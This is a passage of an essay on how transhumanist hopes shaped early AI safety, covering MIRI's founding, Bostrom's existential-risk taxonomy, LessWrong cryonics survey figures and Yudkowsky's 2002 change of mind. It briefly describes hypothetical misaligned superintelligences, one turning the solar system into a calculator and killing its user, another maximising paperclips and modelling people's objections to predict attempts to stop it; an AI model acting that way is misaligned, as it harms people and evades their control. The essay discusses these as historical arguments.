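# Transhumanist hopes and pro-technology identity as motives in AI safety

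## The hopes in question and their place in the origins of AI safety

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence, especially future systems more capable than any human, from causing a catastrophe. Transhumanists have been involved in AI safety since the 1990s. Several were among the first to argue at length that a machine far cleverer than its makers could wipe out humanity, and they also wanted someone to build such a machine.

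The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began in 2000, by its own account, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins to hasten the arrival of machines smarter than people. MIRI now holds that building such machines would by default lead to human extinction, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved the problem of making it safe.

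The early hope and the later warning led to opposite policies, but they rest on the same premise. A machine able to abolish ageing within a few years would have to be enormously better than humans at science and engineering, and such a machine could also kill everyone if its aims were wrong. People who thought such a machine was science fiction had no reason to hope for it in 2000 or to warn about it. One would therefore expect many of the early warnings to come from enthusiasts, whatever one thinks of their judgement.

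### What transhumanists hoped for

According to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), the biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, is himself a central figure in this history. He describes the transhumanist agenda as making enhancement safely available to everyone, and many of his examples are modest, such as a drug that improves memory in healthy people. He also says that transhumanism does not depend on the more radical technologies ever working. The radical ones matter more here because a superhuman AI might make them possible.

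Life extension means medicine that aims to slow or reverse ageing itself, rather than treat one disease after another. A therapy that kept a seventy-year-old's tissues in the condition of a forty-year-old's would count, but a better heart valve would not, though it might also add years. The idea is much older than the transhumanist movement. Bostrom quotes the Marquis de Condorcet, who speculated in the eighteenth century that people might one day die only from accidents or from wearing out, and that the time before they wore out might have no fixed limit.

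Cryonics is the practice of preserving a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. Robert Ettinger launched it in 1962. He argued that chemical activity stops when a body is cold enough and that medicine keeps improving, so doctors can freeze the patient now and leave the repair to a later century. The Alcor Life Extension Foundation, founded in 1972, offers the service. Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let the bodies in their care thaw. Nobody has yet revived a person preserved in this way.

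Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain so that the person's mind continues in it. In Bostrom's description, technicians would first scan the brain in enough detail, perhaps by imaging thin slices of it with automated microscopes. They would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan, combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer. Transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would survive.

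A posthuman is a being, descended from or made out of humans, with capacities far beyond any present human's. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) gave the example of an upload that runs faster than a biological brain, acquires more hardware, and uses its growing intelligence to redesign itself until it has surpassed everyone else. He was warning that a single selfish upload of this kind might stop anyone else from becoming posthuman.

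### What they came to fear

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, from physics to diplomacy to programming. A program that beats every human at Go but can do nothing else does not qualify.

Alignment means making an AI's aims match what its makers, or humanity, want. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives an early example of failure. People ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine is doing what its builders told it to do, so it has not malfunctioned in any ordinary sense. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, counts a system as aligned when it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which might be a person, an institution or humanity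 as a whole. By this definition, an AI can be aligned with its owner and still be a disaster for everyone else.

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An engineered virus that killed every human is an obvious example. The word "potential" is important in this definition, as the history below shows.

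### From mailing lists to institutes

The modern movement took shape in California. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. Bostrom thinks the institute's email list may have mattered more than its conferences. He remembers Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student, and Robin Hanson among its more thoughtful regulars. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a book chapter about Bostrom, places him and Yudkowsky in the same community, along with Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of building machines atom by atom.

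Bostrom wanted something more respectable. In early 1998 he founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce, a British philosopher who hopes to abolish suffering by redesigning the nervous system. In *Announcement*, an email of 2 February, Bostrom (1998) said the association aimed to turn transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline, and promised to raise awareness of "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies concerned. Though only a clause in a mission statement, this shows that risk was on the agenda from the start. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members.

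Yudkowsky was in more of a hurry. On New Year's Day, Yudkowsky (2000) emailed the Extropians list (*SITE*) to announce a long document on how to reach the Singularity, roughly the point at which self-improving AI transforms the world faster than people can follow. He set 2010 as the target date. The document, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), proposed an institution to pursue this goal, and in July he and the Atkinses founded one.

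MIRI says the Singularity Institute's purpose was acceleration, while Burden et al. write that its mission was to build safe advanced AI. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, the institute gave its purpose on its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI that acts to humanity's benefit. The January plan fits MIRI's version better. American charities file these forms after the year they cover, so the word "Friendly" may reflect a slightly later view, and Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger in the institute's first years. Each description is probably true of a different time.

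The institute continued to associate with transhumanists after that change. It sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005, and in 2005 its people gave talks on AI and existential risk at a life extension conference. Its Singularity Summit, which began in 2006, covered regenerative medicine and brain-computer interfaces as well as AI.

Bostrom's 2002 paper comes from the same circle. It appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the World Transhumanist Association had started as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and Bostrom thanked Brian Atkins and Robin Hanson for comments. In the opening summary, Bostrom framed the subject as the passage from a human to a "posthuman" society and the ways it could go wrong. The paper sorted the possible disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch,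 human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives but achieves only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. A whimper is a slow decline in which a posthuman civilisation loses the things people value.

Counting crunches as existential disasters depends on transhumanist values. One of Bostrom's examples is a world government that permanently halts technological progress. If such a government were kind and competent, people might live peaceful lives of eighty years each for the next million years. This would still be an existential disaster on Bostrom's definition, though someone with no wish for posthumanity might call it a great success. Bostrom himself noted that never developing technological civilisation would also count. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs.

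In one passage, Bostrom expressed the hope in personal terms: "Many of us want very much not to die". If a good future has to include the people now alive, he argued, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years away would be a catastrophe, because it would come too late for nearly all of them. He left open whether a good future does have to include them, which he called a deep problem about values.

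Yet his case for superintelligence rested on a different argument. He listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the more likely bangs, but in the same paper called it desirable to get superintelligence early. He reasoned that it could help against other dangers, such as self-replicating nanomachines, and that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later anyway.

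Bostrom then took these questions to Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with money from the entrepreneur James Martin. Ough reports that its early research was mainly about the ethics of human enhancement, and that Sandberg and Bostrom wrote an influential paper there on what whole brain emulation would require. AI became the institute's main focus only in the early 2010s. Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks, and its chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, *Superintelligence*. The institute largely wound down its work on enhancement.

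By then newcomers were also coming to AI safety by routes other than transhumanism. Hanson and Yudkowsky had started a blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006, and in 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts there to start LessWrong, which the EA Forum describes as a community blog devoted to improving human reasoning. The Singularity Institute recruited through LessWrong, where readers could come to worry about AI after reading essays on probability and self-deception, without ever having joined a transhumanist mailing list. The institute sold its Summit in late 2012 and took its present name in January 2013. Success with neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, drew in machine-learning researchers as well. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* labels the years from 2013 to 2022 a time of "separation from transhumanism".

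### Descent, belief and motive

The evidence that AI safety descends in large part from transhumanists does not show that people in the field hold transhumanist aims today. Those who do hold such aims may not be motivated by them in their work. Critics who charge the field with inheriting an ideology need evidence of motive as well as descent.

The best-supported claim is that AI safety descended from transhumanism. The mailing lists supplied the people and the institutions, but some of the central ideas came from elsewhere. In 1965, more than twenty years before *Extropy Magazine*, the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need to make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay popularised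 the word "singularity", raised the possibility of human extinction.

Archival research cannot show whether people now in the field share the founders' hopes, because the field's membership has changed a great deal. People may also share some of those hopes and not others. Someone may badly want a cure for ageing, for example, but regard uploading as a form of death.

Motive is harder still to establish, because a person can hold a hope without acting on it. One rough test is to ask what the person would do differently without the hope. In Bostrom's 2002 paper, the crunches would mostly stop being disasters without the wish to become posthuman, but the bangs would be just as bad, since people can object to extinction without wanting to live for a thousand years. A hope might also have drawn someone into the subject but have little to do with which policy they favour now.

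In January 2026, four veterans of the Extropians list debated advanced AI, and their shared background did not bring agreement. *An extropian festival* (2026), an account of the debate in the online magazine Mindplex, reports that More stressed the risk of going without advanced AI, since everyone alive is dying of ageing and AI could help. Yudkowsky answered that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone dies, and he wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, a designer and long-time Extropian, also took part. The magazine's writer places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp", so his summary of Yudkowsky calls for some caution, but More and Yudkowsky clearly disagreed.

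Descent from the Extropians cannot explain both the push to build superintelligence quickly and the push to forbid it, but transhumanist hopes may still motivate people on both sides. Two people could want the same long future equally and take opposite positions because they disagree about the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Finding out whether these hopes influence the field requires knowing how many people in it hold them, what reasons those who do give for their positions, and what they choose when hope and caution conflict.

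## How many people in AI safety hold these hopes

The most detailed evidence about these hopes comes from surveys of readers of LessWrong, the forum through which the Singularity Institute used to recruit. Volunteers have run the surveys in most years since 2009, usually with questions about cryonics and very long lives. But readers of the forum don't necessarily have any connection to AI safety. In the 2023 survey, 82 of the 558 respondents gave AI as their field, about one in six of those who named a field. That category could include engineers who build commercial AI products as well as people trying to make AI safe.

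### Signing up for cryonics

Signing up for cryonics means making a contract with an organisation such as Alcor and arranging to pay for the preservation. This takes money and effort, so it is better evidence of a hope than agreeing with a statement in a questionnaire.

*2022 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2023) reports the answers of 186 readers. Screwtape is the pseudonym of a volunteer who supports LessWrong meetups around the world and also ran the 2023 survey. The table compares the two years. Its last column gives the median chance of success that each group assigned to cryonics in 2023, as calculated in *Cryonics p(success) estimates are only weakly associated with interest in pursuing cryonics* (McKenzie, 2024).

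| Position on cryonics | 2022 | 2023 | Median estimate of success, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has signed up or is finishing the paperwork | 5 (2.9%) | 24 (4.6%) | 17.5% |
| Would like to but has not got around to it | 43 (25.0%) | 113 (21.5%) | 30% |
| Would like to but cannot in their area | 13 (7.6%) | 40 (7.6%) | not given |
| Still considering it | 55 (32.0%) | 178 (33.8%) | 10% |
| Does not want to | 50 (29.1%) | 152 (28.9%) | 5% |
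| Has never thought about it or does not understand it | 6 (3.5%) | 19 (3.6%) | not given |

In both years, about a third of those who answered had signed up for cryonics or said they would like to, and a little under 30% did not want to. Opposition seems to have been about as common earlier. *LessWrong and cryonics* pools the 2009 to 2014 surveys, excluding people who said they had answered before. At least 28% of those who answered the cryonics question rejected the idea, although the wording of the options changed between years.

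The proportion who have signed up for cryonics is harder to track. In 2016 it was 47 people out of 2,565, or 1.8%, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*. The foundation estimated that about 2,500 people had signed up worldwide and calculated that LessWrong readers were about 50,000 times more likely than the average person to have done so. The higher percentages in 2022 and 2023 may only mean that fewer casual readers took part. Screwtape suspected that the small recent surveys had attracted people who were unusually keen on LessWrong, and keen readers are also likely to know more about cryonics.

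In the 2023 survey, 24 readers had signed up for cryonics and 82 worked in AI, so at most 29% of those in AI had signed up. If they signed up at the same rate as other readers, about four had done so. The true number is probably much nearer four than 24, though it could be somewhat higher than four, because the Brain Preservation Foundation found that respondents who worked with computers were more interested in cryonics than others. Some answers may also have been jokes, since two people in the 2023 survey claimed to be practically certain that Barack Obama is secretly a hippopotamus. In groups this small, a few such answers could move the percentages.

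Screwtape repeated the survey in December 2025 with some of the previous year's questions cut. In *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), he planned an analysis for late January. As of June 2026, LessWrong's *Surveys* index listed no results from the 2025 survey.

### How likely readers think it is

The surveys measure what people expect better than what they want. In one question, respondents estimate the chance that an average person frozen today will be restored to life, assuming that no global catastrophe destroys civilisation first. The median answer was 10% in the pooled surveys of 2009 to 2014, and again in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, a quarter of respondents said 3% or less and a quarter said 30% or more.

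Readers of Astral Codex Ten have been far more doubtful. In a survey of about 2,550 of them, the median estimate that someone preserved today would be revived was 1%. The question did not tell people to assume that civilisation survives, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because dropping that assumption would lower a 10% estimate to 1% only for someone who thought a civilisation-ending catastrophe was 90% likely. The blog is written by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who ran the early LessWrong surveys. It shares much of LessWrong's outlook and sends many people there, yet its readers gave a much lower estimate. It would therefore be rash to assume that AI safety researchers give the same answers as LessWrong readers.

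Another LessWrong survey question is about the probability that someone alive now will reach the age of 1,000. It is labelled "anti-agathics", a science-fiction word for drugs that prevent ageing. The median answer was 25% in 2022 and 20% in 2023. The 2023 answers were even more scattered than those on cryonics, with the middle half running from 3% to 60%. When Alexander ran the surveys, a respondent complained that the question could refer either to a randomly chosen living person or to at least one living person. The difference matters because someone might be fairly confident that at least one person alive now will live to 1,000 and still put their own chances close to zero.

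The median respondent to the Astral Codex Ten survey saw a 5% chance that technology able to keep them permanently young would arrive before they died, five times the median estimate for cryonics. Some people may decline cryonics partly because they think medicine has a better chance of saving them, so a low sign-up rate could understate their hopes for a longer life.

Expecting a technological upheaval does not seem to make people confident that they will live for centuries. In the 2023 LessWrong survey, 397 respondents gave a year for the Singularity, and their median answer was 2040. The median respondent was 29 and would be in their mid-forties by then. Yet the typical respondent thought it unlikely that anyone now living would reach 1,000.

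The two LessWrong probability questions don't measure whether respondents think a long life would be good. A respondent could think it 60% likely that someone will reach the age of 1,000 and find the prospect appalling, or think it 3% likely and want it very much. The cryonics question in the table comes closer to measuring desire, but it misses people who would like to live much longer and think cryonics is hopeless. Among Astral Codex Ten readers, the most common main objection to cryonics was the lack of scientific evidence that it preserves memory and identity (32%), followed by cost (24%) and fear of waking up in bad circumstances (15%). Only the last has much to do with whether a person wants a longer life, and it concerns the conditions of that life more than its length.

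### Readers who disliked the idea

In a 2016 survey of LessWrong, 252 of 1,766 respondents (14%) named cryonics as one of their major frustrations with the site. The Brain Preservation Foundation thinks LessWrong readers know so much about cryonics because Yudkowsky and Hanson, whom it counts among the community's founders, both advocated it in public.

A complaint of this kind shows that readers did not all share the founders' enthusiasm, even on the site where one would most expect them to. The person complaining may not oppose life extension, and might simply think that cryonics makes the forum look foolish.

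The foundation also scored the 2016 answers from 0 to 5 and found that people in biology, neuroscience and statistics were less interested in cryonics than people who worked with computers. Respondents with doctorates were less interested than others. The foundation suggested that they might just be older, since interest falls with age, or that they might be reacting to the weak scientific evidence for cryonics. If the evidence is the reason, AI safety researchers with scientific training might be more sceptical than the average reader.

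However, respondents who identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has led many people into AI safety, were more interested than others. The foundation describes its scoring as relatively crude, so all of these comparisons are weak evidence.

### Why belief and action come apart

In the 2012 survey, Alexander noticed that the people most confident in cryonics did not seem to be the ones who had signed up. About a sixth of long-standing members had signed up and no newcomers had, yet the long-standing members gave cryonics a lower chance of success.

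The 2013 survey showed the same pattern. On average, experienced members estimated a 15% chance of revival and newcomers 21%, a difference that was only marginally significant. Among experienced members, 13% had signed up, while again no newcomers had. Of the newcomers, 48% rejected the idea of signing up, compared with a quarter of experienced members.

Alexander's explanation was that long-standing members had become more willing to act on a small chance of a large benefit. Someone who values another few centuries of life very highly might pay for a 15% chance of getting them, just as people buy insurance against a fire they do not expect. Alexander thought time spent on LessWrong might teach this attitude. *LessWrong and cryonics* raises another possibility, that the older members differed from newcomers from the start. More of them may have been committed transhumanists with a scientific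 education, while many newcomers had arrived through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. If so, the forum was partly losing its original transhumanist character as it grew.

Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong user, objected that averages can hide what individuals are doing. He found that among experienced members in the 2013 data, those signed up for cryonics gave it a 26% chance on average, compared with 12% among those who weren't. So belief and action went together within that group. The group's average was low because most members had not signed up and were pessimistic. If 13% of them said 26% and the other 87% said 12%, the average would be about 14%, close to the figure Alexander reported.

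Porter's point removes most of the paradox. But the experienced members who signed up were only slightly more hopeful (26%) than the average newcomer (21%), and no newcomer had signed up. Some other difference between the groups must explain this, such as money, age, or the time people take to make a large purchase after first hearing of it.

The pooled data from 2009 to 2014, with about 2,500 sufficiently complete responses, also suggest that belief in cryonics plays a modest part in signing up for it. *LessWrong and cryonics* found a correlation of 0.27 between people's estimates of its chance of success and how far along they were towards signing up, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. Karma, the points users earn when others vote for their posts, had almost no correlation with either signing up (0.06) or the estimate (−0.04). Karma roughly measures involvement in the forum,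 so this gives little support to the idea that LessWrong itself was turning people into cryonicists.

McKenzie's medians from 2023 show the same loose connection. Median confidence in cryonics was highest, at 30%, among people who wanted to sign up but had not got around to it. It was 17.5% among those who had signed up and 10% among those still considering it. The 17.5% figure is based on at most 24 people, so a few different answers could change it a good deal.

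One commenter on McKenzie's analysis suggested age as an explanation. Young people have less money and less fear of dying soon, so they put off signing up, and they may be optimistic because they expect cryonics to have improved by the time they need it. The question is about someone frozen today, so expected improvements shouldn't affect the answer, but a 25-year-old might answer for themselves instead.

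Another commenter pointed out that respondents have to assume no catastrophe destroys civilisation, which someone worried about AI may not believe. Suppose a reader gives cryonics a 30% chance of working if civilisation survives, but thinks there is a 60% chance that it won't survive. Their real estimate of being revived is then 12%, and they could reasonably decide that cryonics is a poor investment until the larger problem is solved. In the survey, they would look like an optimist who has not got around to signing up, when they are really putting AI first.

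The same example shows why sign-up figures are weak evidence of motive. A contract with Alcor is decent evidence that someone wants to be revived after death, but it does not show that this wish brought them into AI safety.

### Evidence closer to the researchers

The Brain Preservation Foundation describes Yudkowsky as a public advocate of cryonics, which fits the Singularity Institute's early history. But a list of prominent enthusiasts would be very weak evidence of how common the enthusiasm is, because researchers who think cryonics is nonsense have no reason to publish essays about not signing up.

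Surveys of alignment researchers avoid that problem, though they have mostly asked about other things. In the spring of 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists separately. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) reports about 375 participants, around 250 of them effective altruists, which leaves roughly 125 alignment researchers. The results concern research priorities, personality and moral outlook more than hopes for the distant future.

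Some of the answers are what one would expect from people open to transhumanism. The alignment researchers scored low on traditionalism, which in this questionnaire means valuing social stability, authority and custom. They scored higher than the effective altruists on liberty, meaning individual freedom and resistance to government control. But many people with no interest in cryonics or longer lives would give similar answers.

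Berg also found that the alignment researchers were rather cautious about taking risks, whereas Alexander describes people who sign up for cryonics because they are happy to gamble. Both can be true, since cryonics can also appeal to cautious people as a kind of insurance, but the difference is another reason to doubt that sign-up rates among forum readers carry over to researchers.

Perhaps the most useful result for this question is that alignment researchers badly misjudged one another's views. Berg asked them for their own views and for predictions of their colleagues' views. They expected colleagues to see progress in AI capabilities as incompatible with progress in alignment, but most did not. They also expected colleagues to predict artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work) within five years, but most did not, at least in 2024. And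 they underestimated how hopeful the rest of the field was about making progress in time. Researchers presumably discuss these questions all the time, since they are central to their work. They probably talk less at work about whether they want to be frozen or to live for centuries, so a researcher's impression that nearly everyone in the field shares these hopes, or that hardly anyone does, is weak evidence.

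## From hastening superintelligence to making it safe first

Yudkowsky's case helps show how these hopes affect what people do, because he held them, changed policy and wrote down why. He explained the change in a series of autobiographical posts in September 2008, about six years after he stopped trying to build a superintelligence as fast as possible.

He wrote them to teach readers how to reason and to persuade other would-be builders of AI that they were repeating his mistake, so he had some reason to make the mistake look stark. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he also admits that he cannot stand to read his old writing, that he is unsure of the order of events, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. But some of his emails from the 1990s survive, and they mostly agree with what he remembered.

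### Why he was in a hurry

*Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins with a book Yudkowsky read at age nine, *A Step Farther Out* by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, which answered predictions from the 1960s and 1970s that the Earth would soon run out of resources. Yudkowsky came away believing that scientists and engineers had produced most of what was good in modern life, against the resistance of people who had once opposed smallpox vaccination and anaesthetics in childbirth. He particularly disliked anyone who claimed to take a middle position and said that technology has risks as well as benefits. He suspected them of wanting applause or planning to regulate the technology out of existence.

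In 2008 he still thought much of this was right. He cited an estimate that the US Food and Drug Administration prevents 5,000 casualties a year by screening out harmful drugs but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. One reader replied that the estimate omits the harm the agency prevents by deterring people from trying to sell quack remedies. Another doubted that a lesson from medicine applies to technology in general, arguing that an unsafe steam engine in 1800 could kill a few dozen people at worst and that the destructive power of technology has grown since. The second objection is stronger for AI, because a good record with machines that fail on a small scale is weak evidence about one whose first failure could kill everybody.

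Yudkowsky was especially enthusiastic about intelligence because he thought he had received an unfairly large share of it. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalls wanting to correct this by making everyone else smarter too. When he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, he immediately decided to spend his life bringing one about. That November, in *Sites*, a mailing-list announcement of his new web pages, Yudkowsky (1996) gave readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

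Fear of his own death seems to have had little to do with Yudkowsky's wish to hasten superintelligence. In an archived email exchange from December 1998, a correspondent told him that their first loyalty was to themselves, and that they wanted the Singularity to transform their mind rather than delete it. Yudkowsky answered that "What matters is that the intelligence exist", that he would then have handed over the responsibility, and that all anyone could do was open the box and find out whether they lived. Someone who wanted superintelligence mainly as a cure for ageing would have cared much more about whether he survived. Ten years later, Yudkowsky described his younger self as caring about "The Future" more than his own life.

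### The argument that it had to be good

People told Eliezer Yudkowsky that an intelligent machine need not be good. At first he thought they were denying an obvious link between intelligence and ethics, since a chimpanzee can't understand a moral dilemma. He concluded that a superintelligence would be extremely moral. By 1997 he wanted a proof, and *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs the one he came up with.

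Either life has a meaning, in the sense that some things really are right, or it has none. If it has none, all outcomes are worth zero and no choice is better than any other. If it has one, humans have failed to discover it in 2,500 years of philosophy and need something cleverer to find it for them. Now let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and G the gain from building a superintelligence if it does. The expected gain from building is

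p × G + (1 − p) × 0,

which is positive however small p may be. This also gave him an answer to anyone who said that the machine would wipe out humanity. Either that would be the right thing to do, or nothing was right and the objector had no grounds for complaint.

The mistake is in valuing the second case at zero. Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing, that any mind that understands what is right will feel bound to do it. Suppose instead that a machine can understand perfectly well that people want to live and be unmoved by this. Their wish still matters, at least to them, even though no argument would compel the machine to respect it. The second case then includes a loss L, the death of everyone, and the expected gain becomes p × G − (1 − p) × L. If p is a half, G is 10 and L is 100, the expected gain is −45. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the case he had valued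 at zero could make the expected gain negative.

He was good at finding flaws in arguments and would have found this flaw if an opponent had made the argument. He said he had asked whether he was allowed to believe views he liked and whether he was forced to believe views he disliked.

### New reasons for the same plan

Yudkowsky's views began to shift in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about molecular nanotechnology, the atom-by-atom engineering that Drexler had popularised. Some fellow enthusiasts claimed that defending against hostile nanomachines would be easy. Yudkowsky thought this was absurd, because nobody could even keep computer networks secure, and attack had had the advantage over defence since 1945. By the end of the debate he had noticed for the first time that humanity might not survive. He told himself that he must have been too attached to the technology's expected benefits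 to see this earlier.

According to *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky concluded that he had to build AI at full speed, as he had already been planning to do, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. An email in the September 1998 archive confirms that he was arguing this way at the time. In *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, apparently explaining why he would not wait for technology to improve human brains first, he wrote that he could not rely on the world surviving that long. He added that he trusted humans even less than AIs, and that the first people with enhanced brains would just build AIs themselves.

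*That Tiny Note of Discord* describes a second, smaller problem that Yudkowsky noticed in 2000. He still believed his proof, but he realised that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. Those people would have a reason to back a rival project that respected their wish. His own premises allowed him to dismiss this, but Brian Atkins was funding the new Singularity Institute and would presumably prefer not to die. Yudkowsky did not want to take Atkins's money for something Atkins would regret, so he began to work out how to write a fallback morality into an AI, in case it failed to discover the true one.

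The result was Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a long analysis of how to design an AI with benevolent goals and how its psychology might differ from a human's. He now had a technical subject to get better at, which he later thought mattered far more than his odd reason for starting.

Yudkowsky's plan barely changed. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* says that in 2001 he still treated Friendly AI as insurance against an unlikely event and still wanted to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. He had, however, given up his 1999 idea of an open-source project in which everyone would try everything at once. A note he added to *The Plan to Singularity* after the institute's founding likewise says that the institute did not plan to develop AI by an open-source method at that time. He later thought that conceding points a little at a time had made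 things worse, because he could repair his case after each concession and never had to ask whether the plan made sense.

### The break in 2002

A science-fiction story he was trying to write finally changed his mind. Its plot depended on a physical effect that forced events towards a particular outcome, with no mind behind it. He already knew that human intelligence and natural selection did something similar, and with three examples he saw what they had in common. Each was what he called an optimisation process, which pushes the world into a narrow range of its possible states. Natural selection, for instance, produces eyes without any understanding of what an eye is.

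He could now describe a superintelligence without using words like "wise". It needs a model that predicts what each possible action will lead to, and a ranking of outcomes from better to worse (a utility function). It takes the action that leads to the highest-ranked outcome. More intelligence gives it a more accurate model and more actions to choose from, but doesn't improve the ranking. A machine that ranked paperclips highest would therefore become better at making paperclips. Understanding why people object to this would help it predict what they might do to stop it.

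He then re-examined his 1997 design and decided that, to the extent it was coherent enough to do anything, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. Humanity would have died for no purpose. Presumably, a machine searching for an unknown purpose would collect whatever is useful for any purpose and never find one.

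In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that until late 2002 he believed the Singularity could not go wrong. He thought nanotechnology might kill everyone first, but if humanity survived long enough to build a superintelligence, the superintelligence would be too clever to be corrupted. Even after he began writing about Friendly AI, he did not really feel that he could fail, much as a teenager who knows the accident statistics may still not wear a seat belt. Then he suddenly realised that he had to stop and admit he did not yet know how to build a safe superintelligence.

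The date may be a little off. A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* thought most of this had happened about a year earlier, and remembered intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. Both memories could be accurate, because anyone following the institute from outside would have seen a long document about benevolent AI in 2001 and assumed its author had changed his mind, though by his own account he was still hedging.

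He still wanted a superintelligence, but now he wanted to make it safe first. In 2008 he still expected to build one once he understood how. He also still agreed with technophiles about the harm regulation does, though he had become more sympathetic to their opponents' arguments about recklessness. When he thought of people's misfortunes, he now thought first of death and old age.

It is less clear that Yudkowsky's confidence changed. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), an essay on the EA Forum, lists a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction from each stage of his career. Its author later said that a second version should either drop the claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it better, and acknowledged that Yudkowsky had developed many of the first arguments about AI risk. Still, the list is a reason to read Yudkowsky's account of 2002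 as describing a change from one firm conviction to another, as some readers did in 2008. One of them asked how much his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current beliefs.

### Giving up the technology

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave a different answer in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics more than nuclear weapons, because their products could copy themselves and a small group might make them with little more than knowledge. He proposed relinquishment, an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies and to limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons.

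Joy was a technologist himself, and he took the predictions of people like the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil seriously enough to be frightened by them. Transhumanists nevertheless rejected his proposal. Many of them wanted the same technologies for medicine, and it is hard to develop machines that can rebuild damaged tissue molecule by molecule without also developing machines that can take it apart. They also doubted that a ban would hold. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the usual argument that if one country outlaws nanotechnology, somebody will develop it in another country or underground. Yudkowsky says he went over these arguments again in 2001, just after accepting that AI could be dangerous, when he should have been asking whether his own plan was still any good.

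Bostrom made a more careful version of the case in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He accepted that a leaky ban is sometimes good enough. The ozone layer can recover even if a few factories go on making chemicals that damage it, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating weapons might end humanity. He also thought that people probably couldn't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent governments. But they could still influence how quickly each technology arrived, and in what order.

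His alternative, which he called differential technological development, was to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology this would mean producing vaccines, sensors and antiviral drugs sooner while delaying the development and spread of biological weapons. In nanotechnology it would mean having defences in place before many governments could attack.

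Bostrom's principle suited people who liked technology but had come to fear one piece of it. Yudkowsky despised the "middle way" between technophiles and technophobes, and he says that any step back from charging ahead had felt like joining the people he looked down on. Under the principle, a person can want vaccines as soon as possible and engineered plagues never, without being half-hearted about technology in general. Someone who wants safe AI before powerful AI can see themselves as a technologist with views about the order of development, rather than as a Luddite.

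The principle of differential development does not tell anyone how fast to build AI, because AI is both a danger and a possible defence. Yudkowsky's 1998 plan to get AI before nanotechnology fits the principle if one believes that superintelligence is safe. His plan after 2002, to work out how to make superintelligence safe before building it, also fits, as does Bostrom's case for getting it early. These positions differ in their estimates of how dangerous superintelligence would be.

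### Did the hopes cause the choice?

After Yudkowsky changed his mind, he asked how to build superintelligence properly. Someone who was terrified of it and didn't want its benefits might have asked first how to prevent it. An obvious explanation is that he wanted those benefits, but there are at least four others, and his history gives some evidence on each.

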